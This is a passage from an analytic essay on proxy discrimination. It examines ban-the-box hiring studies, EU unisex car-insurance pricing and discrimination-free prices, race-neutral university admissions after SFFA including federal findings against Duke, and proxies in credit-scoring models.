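Managers who could no longer see criminal records did not shift weight to the remaining facts according to how well those facts predicted a record, as a regression would. According to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, having a GED instead of a diploma predicts a criminal record much better than race does, partly because many prisoners earn a GED. Yet callbacks did not depend on whether applicants had a GED or a diploma, before or after the laws. A longer employment gap may have hurt applicants more after employers stopped asking about records, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell.

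Agan and Starr concluded that employers exaggerate the racial difference in conviction rates. A rough calculation supports them. A felony record reduced an applicant's chance of a callback by about 5.2 percentage points. If managers inferred records from race using the estimated conviction rates of 25% and 6%, hiding the records should have widened the racial gap in callbacks by 0.19 × 5.2, or about 1 point. To widen it by 3.7 points, managers would have had to believe that conviction rates differed by about 70 percentage points. However, the estimated effect of the laws is only just statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a true effect of 1 point. The experiment is therefore better evidence that managers used race in place of the missing record than of how much they overestimated the racial difference in conviction rates.

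### Why the employment studies disagree

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, measured employment rather than callbacks. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, to compare places that adopted the laws at different times between 2004 and 2014, focusing on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. After a law took effect, employment in this group fell by 3.4 percentage points among Black men and by 2.3 points among Hispanic men, although the Hispanic result was only marginally significant.

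Some of their other results fit statistical discrimination. Employment rose among older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have been in prison recently, and a general dislike of Black workers would not explain that. The losses were also larger when national unemployment was high and employers could still fill jobs after turning away whole groups of applicants.

Later work has cast some doubt on the 3.4-point estimate. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrected mistakes in the record of which laws applied where. The estimate from the Current Population Survey hardly changed, but in the much larger American Community Survey, the estimated effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The two surveys' results differed significantly, and neither their samples nor their weighting seemed to explain why.

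Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis to 2019. They reproduced the employment loss among young Black men for 2004 to 2014, but found a small, statistically insignificant gain for 2014 to 2019 and no significant effect over the whole period. They suspect the earlier loss is spurious. It came mainly from laws that applied only to state government jobs. Those laws appeared to reduce Black men's employment by about 10 percentage points, even though only about 2% of the sample held such jobs. The apparent effect also disappeared in places with many state employees, where it should have been strongest.

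A more general problem with the early estimates is that few of the laws applied to private employers before 2014, and state and local governments employed only about 5% of the young men in the survey. To reduce total employment by 3.4 points through those jobs alone, the laws would have had to eliminate about two-thirds of them. Private employers could have dropped the question voluntarily and then discriminated, but that effect would have had to be large. Agan and Starr avoided this problem by studying private businesses whose forms they could see.

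The later studies haven't shown that the laws are harmless either. Over the full period, Kaestner and Wang estimate a loss of 2.1 points for young Black men, with a margin of error that includes both zero and Doleac and Hansen's 3.4. Most of the men in these surveys were not applying for a job covered by a new law, which makes any effect hard to detect. Employers may also have ignored the laws or run background checks early. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey of Minneapolis–St Paul in which 21% of businesses still had the question on their forms.

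Some studies measure whether the laws help people with criminal records, which is a separate question from whether employers turn to race. Craigie found that the laws made people with convictions about 4 percentage points more likely to hold a public job. CCRC's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* reports that Craigie's study also found no evidence of racial stereotyping in public employment. A study of Seattle's law found no meaningful effect on people with records, and a study of Massachusetts's law found a negative one, though employment trends there seem to have diverged before the law.

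The racial gap in callbacks can also grow a lot while Black men's employment changes little. In the published results, as J-PAL reports them, the callback rate for Black applicants went from 10.7% to 10.4% while the white rate rose by more than 3 points, so the gap grew mostly because white applicants gained. Young Black men might then have lost some opportunities to white competitors without a noticeable fall in their overall employment, especially when jobs were plentiful. The callback experiment remains the best evidence of substitution because it varied names and records directly and measured employers' decisions when the record was missing.

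### Car insurance after *Test-Achats*

European insurers used to charge young men more than young women for car insurance because young men cause more expensive accidents. A 2004 EU directive generally prohibited sex-based differences in premiums but let member states make exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice ended the exceptions on 1 March 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats. HM Treasury summarised the ruling as meaning that insurers' use of sex as a risk factor should not produce individual differences in premiums and benefits. The ban took effect on 21 December 2012.

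The European Commission's guidelines still allow factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". Engine power may well qualify, but the guidelines give no method for separating the risk a powerful engine creates from the risk it predicts only because it correlates with the driver's sex. An insurer can delete sex from its pricing model and refit it, and has a commercial reason to prefer this, because also removing the proxy effect would make the model less accurate.

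Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, estimated how the European ban on pricing by sex would change the difference between men's and women's premiums. They used about 37,700 liability contracts from a German insurer, each for a single driver. The contracts date from 2011, before the ban, so the study simulates its effect and doesn't measure what insurers charged afterwards. Under the old prices, women aged 21 to 25 paid about €129 a year less than comparable men. Men and women paid roughly the same between 26 and 65, and women aged 71 to 75 paid about €37 more.

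Aseervatham and colleagues then compared two ways of removing sex from the pricing model. They either deleted it and refitted the model or used Pope and Sydnor's correction, which stops the remaining factors from absorbing its effect. The two methods gave almost identical prices for drivers between 26 and 65, but different prices for the youngest and oldest drivers. The difference was largest for young women, who would keep part of their old discount if the insurer only deleted sex.

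Their regressions also show that, across all drivers, no single factor replaced much of the effect of sex. In the simplest version, removing sex raised the price of each kilowatt of engine power from €0.294 to €0.306 a year. Men's cars had about 15 more kilowatts on average, so the increase added only about 19 cents to the average gap between men's and women's premiums. The price of driving an extra 1,000 kilometres fell slightly, from €6.64 to €6.60, so mileage did not replace any of the effect.

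Engine power was a stronger proxy for sex among drivers aged 21 to 25, with a correlation of about 0.31. Aseervatham and colleagues warn that insurers could easily strengthen such proxies by letting the effect of engine power or mileage on premiums vary with age. In their simulation, a factor whose correlation with sex was 0.6 restored about 30% of the gap that the ban should have removed, close to the 36% expected from squaring the correlation.

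They also point out that removing sex from the model hardly reduced how well it explained premiums, and take this as a sign that other factors captured its effect. That inference is weak because sex made little difference to most drivers' premiums in the first place.

The German regressions did not include occupation, which could be a stronger proxy because some occupations are overwhelmingly male or female. When the ban took effect, the director of AA Insurance said that it had led insurers to reassess age, occupation, postcode and car model, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Gender Neutral Insurance*. This does not show that insurers gave occupation more weight or used it to recover sex. Testing that would require price quotes from before and after the ban for drivers who differ only in occupation. If insurers were using occupation to replace sex, premiums for mostly female occupations should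 have fallen relative to others without any change in the risk of the occupations themselves.

Driving data from a device in the car would need a similar test. An insurer that starts recording speed and braking after the ban may be looking for a proxy for sex, or it may have found a better measure of how a person drives. A general rise in premiums would not show whether insurers were using proxies either. Aseervatham and colleagues cite studies that found such rises in Montana and Michigan after similar bans, but insurers may have raised premiums to cover the cost of changing their prices or because they were unsure who would buy.

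### The discrimination-free price

Mathias Lindholm and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that would let insurers keep engine power as a risk factor without also using it to guess a driver's sex. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) explains it by comparing three prices. The "best-estimate price" is the expected cost of claims given everything the insurer knows, including sex. The "unawareness price" is the expected cost given only the permitted facts. It equals an average of the best-estimate prices for men and women, weighted by how likely a person with those permitted facts is to be a man or a woman:

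unawareness price = Σ (best-estimate price for each sex) × (probability of that sex, given the permitted facts).

The guess about sex enters through these probabilities. The discrimination-free price replaces them with weights that are the same for everybody, usually the shares of men and women among all policyholders:

discrimination-free price = Σ (best-estimate price for each sex) × (that sex's share of all policyholders).

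Suppose half of an insurer's customers drive small cars and half drive powerful ones. Men are 25% of the small-car drivers and 75% of the powerful-car drivers. A powerful car adds €100 to expected claims, and being a man adds another €100.

| Driver | Best-estimate price | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, small car | €300 | €325 | €350 |
| Man, small car | €400 | €325 | €350 |
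| Woman, powerful car | €400 | €475 | €450 |
| Man, powerful car | €500 | €475 | €450 |

When the insurer removes sex as an input, the powerful car costs €150 more to insure, although it adds only €100 of risk. The other €50 comes from the car's association with men, and a woman who drives one pays it too. The discrimination-free price removes that €50. Men still pay more on average, because more of them drive powerful cars.

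The calculation extends Pope and Sydnor's idea to models in which sex and other factors interact, including neural networks. With such interactions, the insurer's prices may not cover its claims. If men in powerful cars cost €600 instead of €500, average claims in the example would be €437.50, but the average discrimination-free price would be only €425. The insurer would have to choose different weights or adjust its prices another way.

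*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the method as removing both the direct and the indirect causal effects of the trait. This is true only under certain assumptions about how the trait, the other factors and the claims are related. Like Pope and Sydnor's correction, the method needs data on the trait, so if a regulator forbade insurers to record customers' sex, they could use only the unawareness price.

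### Less information under the same inspection

Both cases remove information while inspection stays the same. Managers in New Jersey and New York did not have to justify their callbacks before or after the laws, and federal law already forbade them to consider race. In the German simulation, the only change is whether the model includes sex. The test for blaming inspection needs a condition in which a ban arrives and inspection does not change. That condition is usually missing, but the hiring experiment supplies it and shows that missing information caused the substitution it found.

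Employers may substitute race for criminal records even without a law. Before the laws took effect, employers that chose not to ask about records called back 12.5% of white applicants and 9.4% of Black applicants, while those that asked called back about 11% of each. The two groups of employers may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if managers turn to race whenever they can't see a record. After the laws took effect, the share of applications with the compulsory question fell from about 37% to under 4%, so an official checking the forms would have seen widespread compliance but missed the growing racial gap in callbacks.

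## University admissions after race was ruled out

Managers who could no longer see criminal records used race to guess at them. Universities have had a different problem since June 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA) and struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Both had considered race because they wanted racially diverse classes, and many universities still want them. An admissions office in this position can look for permitted facts, such as parents' education, that will bring in more of the students it used to prefer because of their race, and it doesn't need those facts to predict anything.

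### What diversity costs a race-blind school

Long before the ruling, economists had predicted how such a school would act. Chan and Eyster (2003), in *Does Banning Affirmative Action Lower College Student Quality?*, modelled an admissions office that values both the qualifications and the diversity of its class. If the office can't consider an applicant's group, it may partly ignore qualifications, because the group it wants to admit more of has weaker qualifications on average. Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2008), in *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, found that a race-blind college shifts weight from academic traits that predict performance to social traits that are proxies for race.

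A hypothetical school with 320 places shows why this is inefficient. Its applicants come from two groups and score either 90 or 80. The larger group has 300 applicants who score 90 and 500 who score 80, while the smaller has 20 who score 90 and 200 who score 80. At each score, 20% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one would be the first in their families to attend college.

If the school goes by scores alone, it admits everybody with a 90, including 20 people from the smaller group. Suppose it wants 43 people from that group. If it is allowed to consider group membership, it can replace 23 high scorers from the larger group with 23 people from the smaller group who scored 80. Otherwise, it can favour first-generation applicants. Half of the first-generation applicants who scored 80 come from the smaller group, so admitting 50 of them adds 25 people from that group. They replace 50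 high scorers who are not first-generation, two of whom belong to the smaller group, so the net gain is 23. If the school has only scores to go on, it has to replace 103 high scorers with randomly chosen applicants who scored 80.

| Admissions rule | High scorers turned away | Smaller group's places | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 0 | 20 | 90.0 |
| Scores and group | 23 | 43 | 89.3 |
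| Scores and first-generation status | 50 | 43 | 88.4 |
| Scores, partly ignored | 103 | 43 | 86.8 |

Using data on students at several selective colleges, Fryer and colleagues estimated that race-blind preferences, compared with race-conscious ones, cause a short-run loss similar to that from ignoring standardized test scores. They also expected a longer-run loss, because race-blind preferences weaken the reward for effort. At the invented school, for example, raising a score from 80 to 90 used to raise an applicant's chance of admission from zero to 100%. Under the third rule, it raises a first-generation applicant's chance from 25% to 100% and anyone else's from zero to 80%.

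The losses in the table are based on the assumption that the score measures everything the school should care about. If a first-generation applicant with an 80 has more promise than that score reflects, the school loses less than the table shows and may gain.

### Models trained for equal results

The two high scorers from the smaller group who lost their places illustrate a more general problem. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) studied models that use a protected trait during training, to equalize results between groups, but don't receive it as an input when scoring a new person. Such a model can only equalize results by using features that correlate with the trait.

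Lipton and colleagues' first example has 2,000 imaginary job candidates, half of them women. The past employer hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of it and women 5, so the employer hired far more men. Under the paper's formula, a candidate's chance of being hired passed 50% at about 10 years and reached 99% at 12. They then trained a model to equalize hiring rates using each person's experience and hair length. The model nearly equalized them, with women's rate at about 105% of men's, by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience who would have been hired under the old practice, and hired several long-haired men who had too little experience to be hired before.

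Their second example uses real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They trained one model on the altered records without correction and another to reduce the gap. Neither model used applicants' sex as an input, and other details, such as country and field of interest, predicted sex only a little better than chance. Even so, the corrected model turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose other features resembled the men's. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, but could raise it no further. Separate cut-offs for men and women could make the two rates almost equal while reducing accuracy by less than a percentage point.

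According to *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), a corrected model of this kind helps applicants who choose subfields that have historically attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction, and hurts those who choose machine learning. Women who choose machine learning are therefore hurt too, even though the correction was meant to help women.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for any pair of admission rates, no blind model can be more accurate than the best rule with a separate cut-off for each group. If the permitted features together reveal the trait exactly, a sufficiently powerful blind model can reproduce any rule that uses the trait openly. They warn that this gives practitioners an incentive to add features that predict the trait even if they don't predict the outcome. But SFFA forbids separate cut-offs by race, so universities can't use the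 more accurate and more transparent method.

### California and Texas

Two states tried race-blind admissions long before 2023. Proposition 209, which California's voters approved in 1996, ended racial preferences in University of California admissions from 1998. In a 2022 brief to the Supreme Court, the university reported that enrolment of underrepresented minorities fell by half or more at its most selective campuses.

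Antonovics and Backes (2014), in *The Effect of Banning Affirmative Action on College Admissions Policies and Student Quality*, used the university's records to estimate how much each part of an application counted before and after the ban. They found that campuses changed the weight they gave to SAT scores, high school grades and family background. These changes offset a substantial part of the fall in minority admission rates, but far from all of it. The changes also helped applicants with relatively weak academic credentials and hurt those with strong ones, among both minority and other applicants.

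This is the shift that the theory predicts, except that the average quality of students, measured by their predicted first-year grades, stayed quite stable. This may be because schools only partly restored their diversity. If the invented school settled for 30 people from the smaller group instead of 43, it would have to turn away only about 22 high scorers. The ban would then have reduced its diversity but left its average score at 89.3, the same as when it could consider group.

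In 1996, a federal appeals court barred racial preferences in Texas university admissions in *Hopwood v. Texas*. The state legislature responded in 1997 by guaranteeing a place at any public university to students in the top tenth of their high school class. The rule's only criterion is class rank, but it increases diversity because many Texas high schools are largely Hispanic or largely Black, and the top tenth at each one qualifies. In *Winners and Losers*, Long and Tienda (2008) found that the direct advantage for Black and Hispanic applicants to Texas universities disappeared. They also found some evidence that universities changed the weight they gave other factors in ways that helped these applicants, but not enough to restore their share of admissions.

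Black and Hispanic enrolment at the University of Texas at Austin eventually recovered. According to the Supreme Court's 2013 opinion in *Fisher v. University of Texas*, the entering class was 4.1% Black and 14.5% Hispanic in 1996, when the university still considered race. In 2004, after several years without racial preferences, it was 4.5% Black and 16.9% Hispanic. The number of Hispanic students leaving Texas high schools was also growing, so the percentage plan can't explain all of the recovery.

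Neither state's ban required universities to justify individual decisions to an inspector. The changes in weights therefore look like a response to the bans by universities that kept their goal. However, admissions records can't show why officials made the changes, and universities have other reasons to care about family background.

### Essays, indirect means and a Virginia high school

The majority in SFFA allowed universities to consider an applicant's account of how race affected his or her life, "be it through discrimination, inspiration, or otherwise". Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a Native American applicant who has overcome discrimination. The university may reward the courage this took, but it may not assume that Native Americans are courageous or reward the ancestry itself.

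The Court also ruled out using essays to rebuild the system it had just struck down, and quoted an old precedent that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Fagan points out that this leaves a problem of evidence. A dishonest university could admit the applicant because of race and later attribute the decision to the applicant's courage. The essay and the decision would be the same if courage had been the real reason, so an inspector reading only that file could not tell which reason the university had used. A juror's alleged inattention creates the same difficulty, but in admissions the permitted reason often has to mention race.

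The justices gave mixed signals about criteria other than race. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor wrote that universities could still consider income and recruit people who speak several languages or are the first in their families to attend college. The majority warned against taking legal advice from a dissent, although its warning concerned application essays. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted the plaintiffs' evidence that Harvard could nearly reproduce its racial mix without considering race if it gave poorer applicants half the advantage it gave recruited athletes and ended preferences for the children of donors, alumni and staff.

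A month before SFFA, a federal appeals court upheld race-neutral admissions rules adopted partly to promote diversity. *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* concerned Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia. In 2020 the school board abolished the entrance test and reserved places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each public middle school. It also gave credit for low family income, for learning English as a second language, and for attending a middle school that had sent few pupils before. The people who read applications didn't know the applicants' names or races. Asian American pupils' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%.

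The Fourth Circuit ruled for the board on two grounds. It held that the fall from 73% was the wrong comparison, because there was no particular reason to treat the old policy as the baseline. Asian Americans made up about 49% of applicants and received 54% of offers, so they were still more likely than the average applicant to get an offer. The court also found no discriminatory purpose. Relying on *Feeney*, it held that wanting more Black and Hispanic pupils does not mean a board adopted its policy in order to harm Asian American ones.

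The obvious objection is that places are limited, so a board that sets out to raise some groups' shares must know that another group's share will fall. The majority in SFFA itself called college admissions "zero-sum". The choice of baseline is also debatable. By the Fourth Circuit's measure, a school could deliberately cut a successful group's share of offers without unlawful effect, as long as that share at least matched the group's share of applicants. Justice Alito made this criticism when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024, and only Justice Thomas joined him. The Fourth Circuit's decision remains binding in its five states, which include North Carolina, where Duke University is.

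### The findings against Duke's law school

In a letter of 6 August 2026, the Justice Department (2026) told Duke's law school that the school had discriminated by race in choosing the classes of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The department accused it of using essays and background facts, such as being a first-generation student, as stand-ins for race.

Part of its case comes from internal documents. In April 2023, as the school prepared for the ruling, administrators discussed preferring applicants committed to the rule of law and democratic institutions, "possibly helping our diversity goals". Guidance told reviewers to tag short answers under headings such as "Diversity/Services" and to read weaker academic records in light of first-generation status. The school's published policy was that reviewers did not see applicants' race and that the school would not monitor the class's racial composition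 while making decisions. But in a 2024 memorandum, the admissions dean reported that the previous autumn's class had 23 Black, 27 Latino and 67 Asian or Asian American students.

The rest of the case is statistical. The department compared median scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test.

| Median LSAT score | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted Black applicants | 164 | 166 |
| Admitted Hispanic applicants | 170 | 171 |
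| Admitted white applicants | 172 | 173 |
| Admitted Asian applicants | 173 | 173 |
| Rejected white applicants | 167 | 168 |
| Rejected Asian applicants | 168 | 169 |

The department also fitted a model of admissions decisions. According to the law firm LCW's summary, a Black applicant in 2025 was about 3.5 times as likely to be admitted as an Asian applicant with a similar LSAT score and undergraduate grades. The department found that the differences were larger in earlier years and shrank after SFFA but did not disappear.

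These figures show that either race or something correlated with it, other than scores and grades, strongly influenced admissions. A school that ignored race but gave great weight to first-generation status would also produce a racial gap in a model that contains only scores, grades and race. The department asserts that race-neutral considerations can't explain the gap, but its letter reports no model that includes them.

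If a school ignores race and favours one extra trait, then among applicants with equal scores and grades, the ratio of one group's admission rate to another's can be no larger than the ratio of the shares of those groups that have the trait. For example, if 60% of one group and 20% of the other are first-generation students, the largest possible ratio is 3, and the school would have to reject everyone else to reach it. For first-generation status alone to explain the 2025 figure, it would need to be at least 3.5 times as common among Duke's Black applicants as among comparable Asian applicants, which seems unlikely. Essays are a more plausible explanation, because an applicant who writes about growing up Black has nearly always revealed his or her race. SFFA distinguishes between rewarding such applicants for what they had done and rewarding them for who they were, but the department's model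 can't be used to tell which Duke did.

The documents are ambiguous too. The 2024 memorandum set the goal of "developing effective race-neutral admissions policies", which could be read as a plan to comply or a plan to evade. The department also counts the class of 2023, although the school presumably made most of its offers to that class before the Court ruled at the end of June.

Duke replied that it was reviewing the letter and intended to obey the law in a way that fits its academic mission, according to Fortune's *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants* (2026). The Justice Department is asking for a voluntary settlement, and no court has ruled on its findings. In September 2026 the federal health department, HHS, announced a similar finding against Duke's medical school, accusing it of using "race-revealing proxies". The Justice Department had already said that Yale's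 medical school studied how to use racial proxies to get around the ruling. In October it found discrimination at UCLA's law school.

### Evasion or a neutral policy

The argument that such criteria evade the ban depends on the college's purpose in choosing them. Fagan imagines a college that wants fewer East Asian students and discovers that they tend to combine high test scores with many hours of volunteering. If it marks down that combination for this reason, it has discriminated, even if the rule looks neutral. The Supreme Court has made the same point, writing that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews". The principle seems to apply equally when a college chooses criteria to admit more Black students, and American law generally treats the two purposes alike.

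On the other hand, these criteria treat people of different races identically. At the invented school, half of the first-generation applicants admitted came from the larger group. A white applicant to Duke whose parents never attended college could benefit from the same guidance. Before 2023, universities already valued evidence that applicants had overcome hardship, and considering it arguably measures merit better than looking only at scores. If SFFA's plaintiffs could propose preferences for poorer applicants as a lawful alternative, a university shouldn't have to defend itself merely for noticing that such preferences also increase diversity.

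The two positions differ mainly over a university with both motives. One test is whether the university would keep the criterion if it stopped affecting the racial mix. A preference for first-generation students might well pass, since many universities want those students anyway. Duke's proposed preference for applicants committed to the rule of law is harder to judge, because the administrators' email mentions diversity as a possible benefit but doesn't show whether it was the reason. Case law gives little guidance. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, judges have called location and ancestry proxies for race, but have declined to do the same for pending criminal charges or hairstyles closely associated with race. The paper argues that no technical property separates the two groups and that courts are making a political judgement.

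Fagan proposes a test that mostly does not depend on motive. Among decision rules that achieve a lawful goal equally well, an institution should use the one with the weakest "total proxy power", meaning the one whose inputs are least able to stand in for the protected trait. If two models predict academic performance equally well and only one uses zip codes, the university should choose the other. For cases where one model is slightly more accurate but relies more on proxies, he suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on proxy power.

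The test's result for the invented school depends on the school's goal. If the goal is high scores, the preference for first-generation applicants fails, because selecting on scores alone achieves that goal better. If the goal is to admit people who have overcome disadvantage, the school would have to check whether another measure, such as family wealth, works just as well and reveals less about race. If the goal is racial diversity, the test doesn't work, because a rule with less proxy power would also produce less diversity. Fagan mostly assumes the goal is lawful, but acknowledges that opponents have questioned whether diversity is still a lawful goal, even when pursued by neutral means. The test is also hard to apply to essays, because nobody assigns them a measurable weight.

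His test also requires data. He would leave it to plaintiffs to find the less discriminatory alternative, but only if they can obtain the records to test it.

### Did demands for data change admissions?

The federal government has been trying to obtain such records on a large scale. In August 2025 President Trump gave the Education Department 120 days to expand its regular survey of colleges to check compliance with SFFA. The new survey asks selective colleges for several years of admissions data by race and sex. In April 2026 a federal judge blocked its deadlines for public colleges in 17 states. The law firm Ogletree explains that he found the department probably had the authority to collect the data but had rushed the process. According to AcademicJobs' *The Federal Court Ruling*, a further order protected private colleges belonging to several associations.

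The Justice Department asked Harvard for five years of applicants' grades, test scores, essays, activities, race and results, and sued in February 2026 when it did not get everything it wanted. A judge dismissed the case on 2 November because the department had not shown that it took the required steps before suing (ABC News, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Harvard over federal demand for admissions data*, 2026). He did not decide whether Harvard had discriminated or would eventually have to hand over the data. The department told Quinn that it would file again (*DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed—for Now*, 2026).

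Settlements have gone further. In 2025, Columbia and Brown accepted identical clauses that forbid unlawful racial preferences "by any means" and bar proxies for them, according to Dorf on Law's *Will the Columbia and Brown Agreements Affect Student Body Diversity?* (2025). The University of Virginia promised to report on compliance every quarter through 2028 (University of Virginia, *UVA reaches agreement with US Justice Department on outstanding compliance investigations*). In October 2026, the University of North Carolina, the other defendant in SFFA, admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to curb race-based considerations in exchange for an end to 19 investigations (McConnell, *UNC Reaches Deal with Trump Administration's Justice Department*, 2026).

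This evidence does not yet show that inspection changed whom universities admit. The Duke data are the most detailed, but they stop with the class of 2025, and the school would already have made many of that year's offers when the Justice Department opened its inquiry on 18 April 2025. The decline in racial preferences that the department found after SFFA therefore came almost entirely before the inquiry. The ban may have caused the decline, perhaps along with fear of private lawsuits, since litigation had already exposed Harvard's admissions files in court.

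There is slightly more evidence that universities changed what they wrote down. In November 2023, Duke's admissions dean asked a colleague not to say publicly that the school would have to work harder to enrol a diverse class, because people might later conclude that it hadn't tried. In May 2025, five weeks after the inquiry began, he suggested that looking around during campus visits could help the school judge its diversity without collecting formal statistics. He may have suggested this because of federal inspection or because the school had promised not to monitor race.

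Enrolment figures can't settle the matter either. According to the universities' own figures, in the first year after SFFA the Black share of new students fell from a recent average of 13% to 5% at MIT but stayed at 14% at Yale. Yale may have found better neutral criteria, attracted different applicants or continued to consider race.

The injunctions against the survey could provide a better test. SFFA applies to all these colleges, but only some have had to report their data, so researchers could compare how admissions changed in the two groups. The comparison would be imperfect because the colleges protected by the injunctions are in states or associations that chose to sue, and they may still have to report later. Researchers would also need these colleges to share their admissions records voluntarily.

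## Lending: explained decisions and the 2026 change in federal rules

American lenders, unlike universities, must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally banned lending discrimination only by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance, and gave rejected applicants a right to the lender's reasons. The Senate committee behind the bill expected lenders to be less inclined to discriminate if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. Because the same amendments also banned racial discrimination, comparing lenders before and after 1976 can't show whether the committee was right.

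### What goes into a refusal letter

Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Act, requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must either give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also says that lenders can't omit a main reason because the applicant might not see how it relates to creditworthiness. But lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a letter may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

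Lenders that use scoring models produce these reasons mechanically. Each factor in the model has a standard phrase, called a reason code. In one method the commentary describes, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and reports the factors where the applicant falls furthest below that average.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three factors and accepts anyone with at least 60 points. A good payment record earns up to 40 points, and low debt relative to income earns up to 30. Having no loan from a finance company, which serves people banks turn away, earns another 22. One applicant has such a loan and scores 58.

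| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 36 | 30 | +6 |
| Debt relative to income | 22 | 24 | −2 |
| No finance-company loan | 0 | 11 | −11 |
| Total | 58 | 65 | −7 |

The letter will therefore list the finance-company loan first and debt second. Both reasons are true, but the letter leaves out why the applicant loses 22 points for the loan.

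In this invented market, half of all applicants belong to a protected group. Finance-company loans are common in the group, where 80% of applicants have one, and rare outside it, where 20% do. Payment records and debt are unrelated to either. Among people who are otherwise alike, having the loan lowers creditworthiness by 10 points and belonging to the group lowers it by 20, perhaps because members have less family wealth to fall back on in an emergency. The lender may not use group membership, so it fits the scorecard without it. Someone with the loan has an 80% chance of belonging to the group and someone without it has a 20% chance, so the weight on the loan becomes

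10 + 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 22.

So 12 of the 22 points come from the protected trait. Under the correction that holds the trait constant, the loan would lower her score by 10 points, everybody would receive 6 extra points to keep the average at 65, and she would pass with 64. She can't learn any of this from the letter. She would receive the same letter if group membership made no difference and the loan by itself lowered creditworthiness by 22 points. An applicant from outside the group with the same record would also receive that letter, and also loses 12 points because of other people's group membership.

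This is substitution without concealment, because the lender has honestly reported the feature that took over part of the trait's role. Machine-learning models have much the same problem. They don't assign each feature fixed points that can be compared, so lenders often use Shapley values, which credit each feature with the average change in the prediction from adding it to the model's inputs. These values show which features moved the score, but not why those features predict default.

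The duty to explain could still influence which factors lenders choose. A lender might drop a factor that would look odd or embarrassing in a letter, such as where the applicant buys groceries, and rely on a more respectable one that carries the same information about race. Inspection would then have caused the shift, because the ban alone gives no reason to prefer the respectable factor. This is only a conjecture, and the letters can't confirm it because they list only the factors the lender kept.

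### Forbidding the obvious proxies

An examiner who suspects that the finance-company loan is a proxy might tell the lender to remove it. Prince and Schwarcz, like Hellman, expect a model with plenty of data to find another proxy. They add that the new one will be less intuitive, perhaps a combination of features that no examiner would recognise. Their argument applies when the trait predicts the outcome and the permitted data don't measure whatever makes it predictive. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, note that lenders increasingly use machine learning, sometimes trained on "alternative data" from outside the traditional credit file, which gives a model more possible proxies.

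The argument has an exception that matters for regulators. A model relies less on a proxy when its inputs include a direct measure of the underlying cause. If lack of family wealth accounts for all of the 20 points in the example, adding family wealth as an input brings the weight on the finance-company loan back down to 10, which deleting an input could not do.

Prince and Schwarcz also do not say how much information remains after each deletion. A lender with only a dozen inputs will soon run out of good proxies, so their prediction is most convincing for lenders with thousands of inputs.

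In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues more broadly against regulating lending algorithms by restricting their inputs. She used detailed mortgage records to simulate how an algorithm would price loans, then tested the usual remedies. Excluding race and its proxies ran into the same problems that Yang and Dobbie describe in criminal justice. Restricting lenders to a list of approved inputs makes predictions less accurate, which harms, among others, people whose traditional credit files understate how reliable they are. She also found that letting an algorithm use a protected trait can reduce the disparity in prices.

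Gillis proposes testing results instead. A regulator would run a lender's pricing rule on a set of borrower records and compare the prices that different groups receive. This would detect the effect of the 22-point weight, but the regulator would still have to decide which differences between groups are allowed to affect the price. Gillis wants outcomes to count even in disparate-treatment cases, where courts have traditionally looked for intent or open use of the trait.

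### Do better models work out a borrower's race?

Both arguments are about what a model could do. In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) used actual mortgage data to measure how much a more powerful model gained by inferring race. They matched federal records of mortgage applications, which include race and ethnicity, with a commercial database of loan outcomes, which gave them 9.4 million mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years.

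They compared logistic regression, a traditional method that adds weighted factors, with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Both models had standard information such as income, credit score, loan size relative to home value, and state, but not race.

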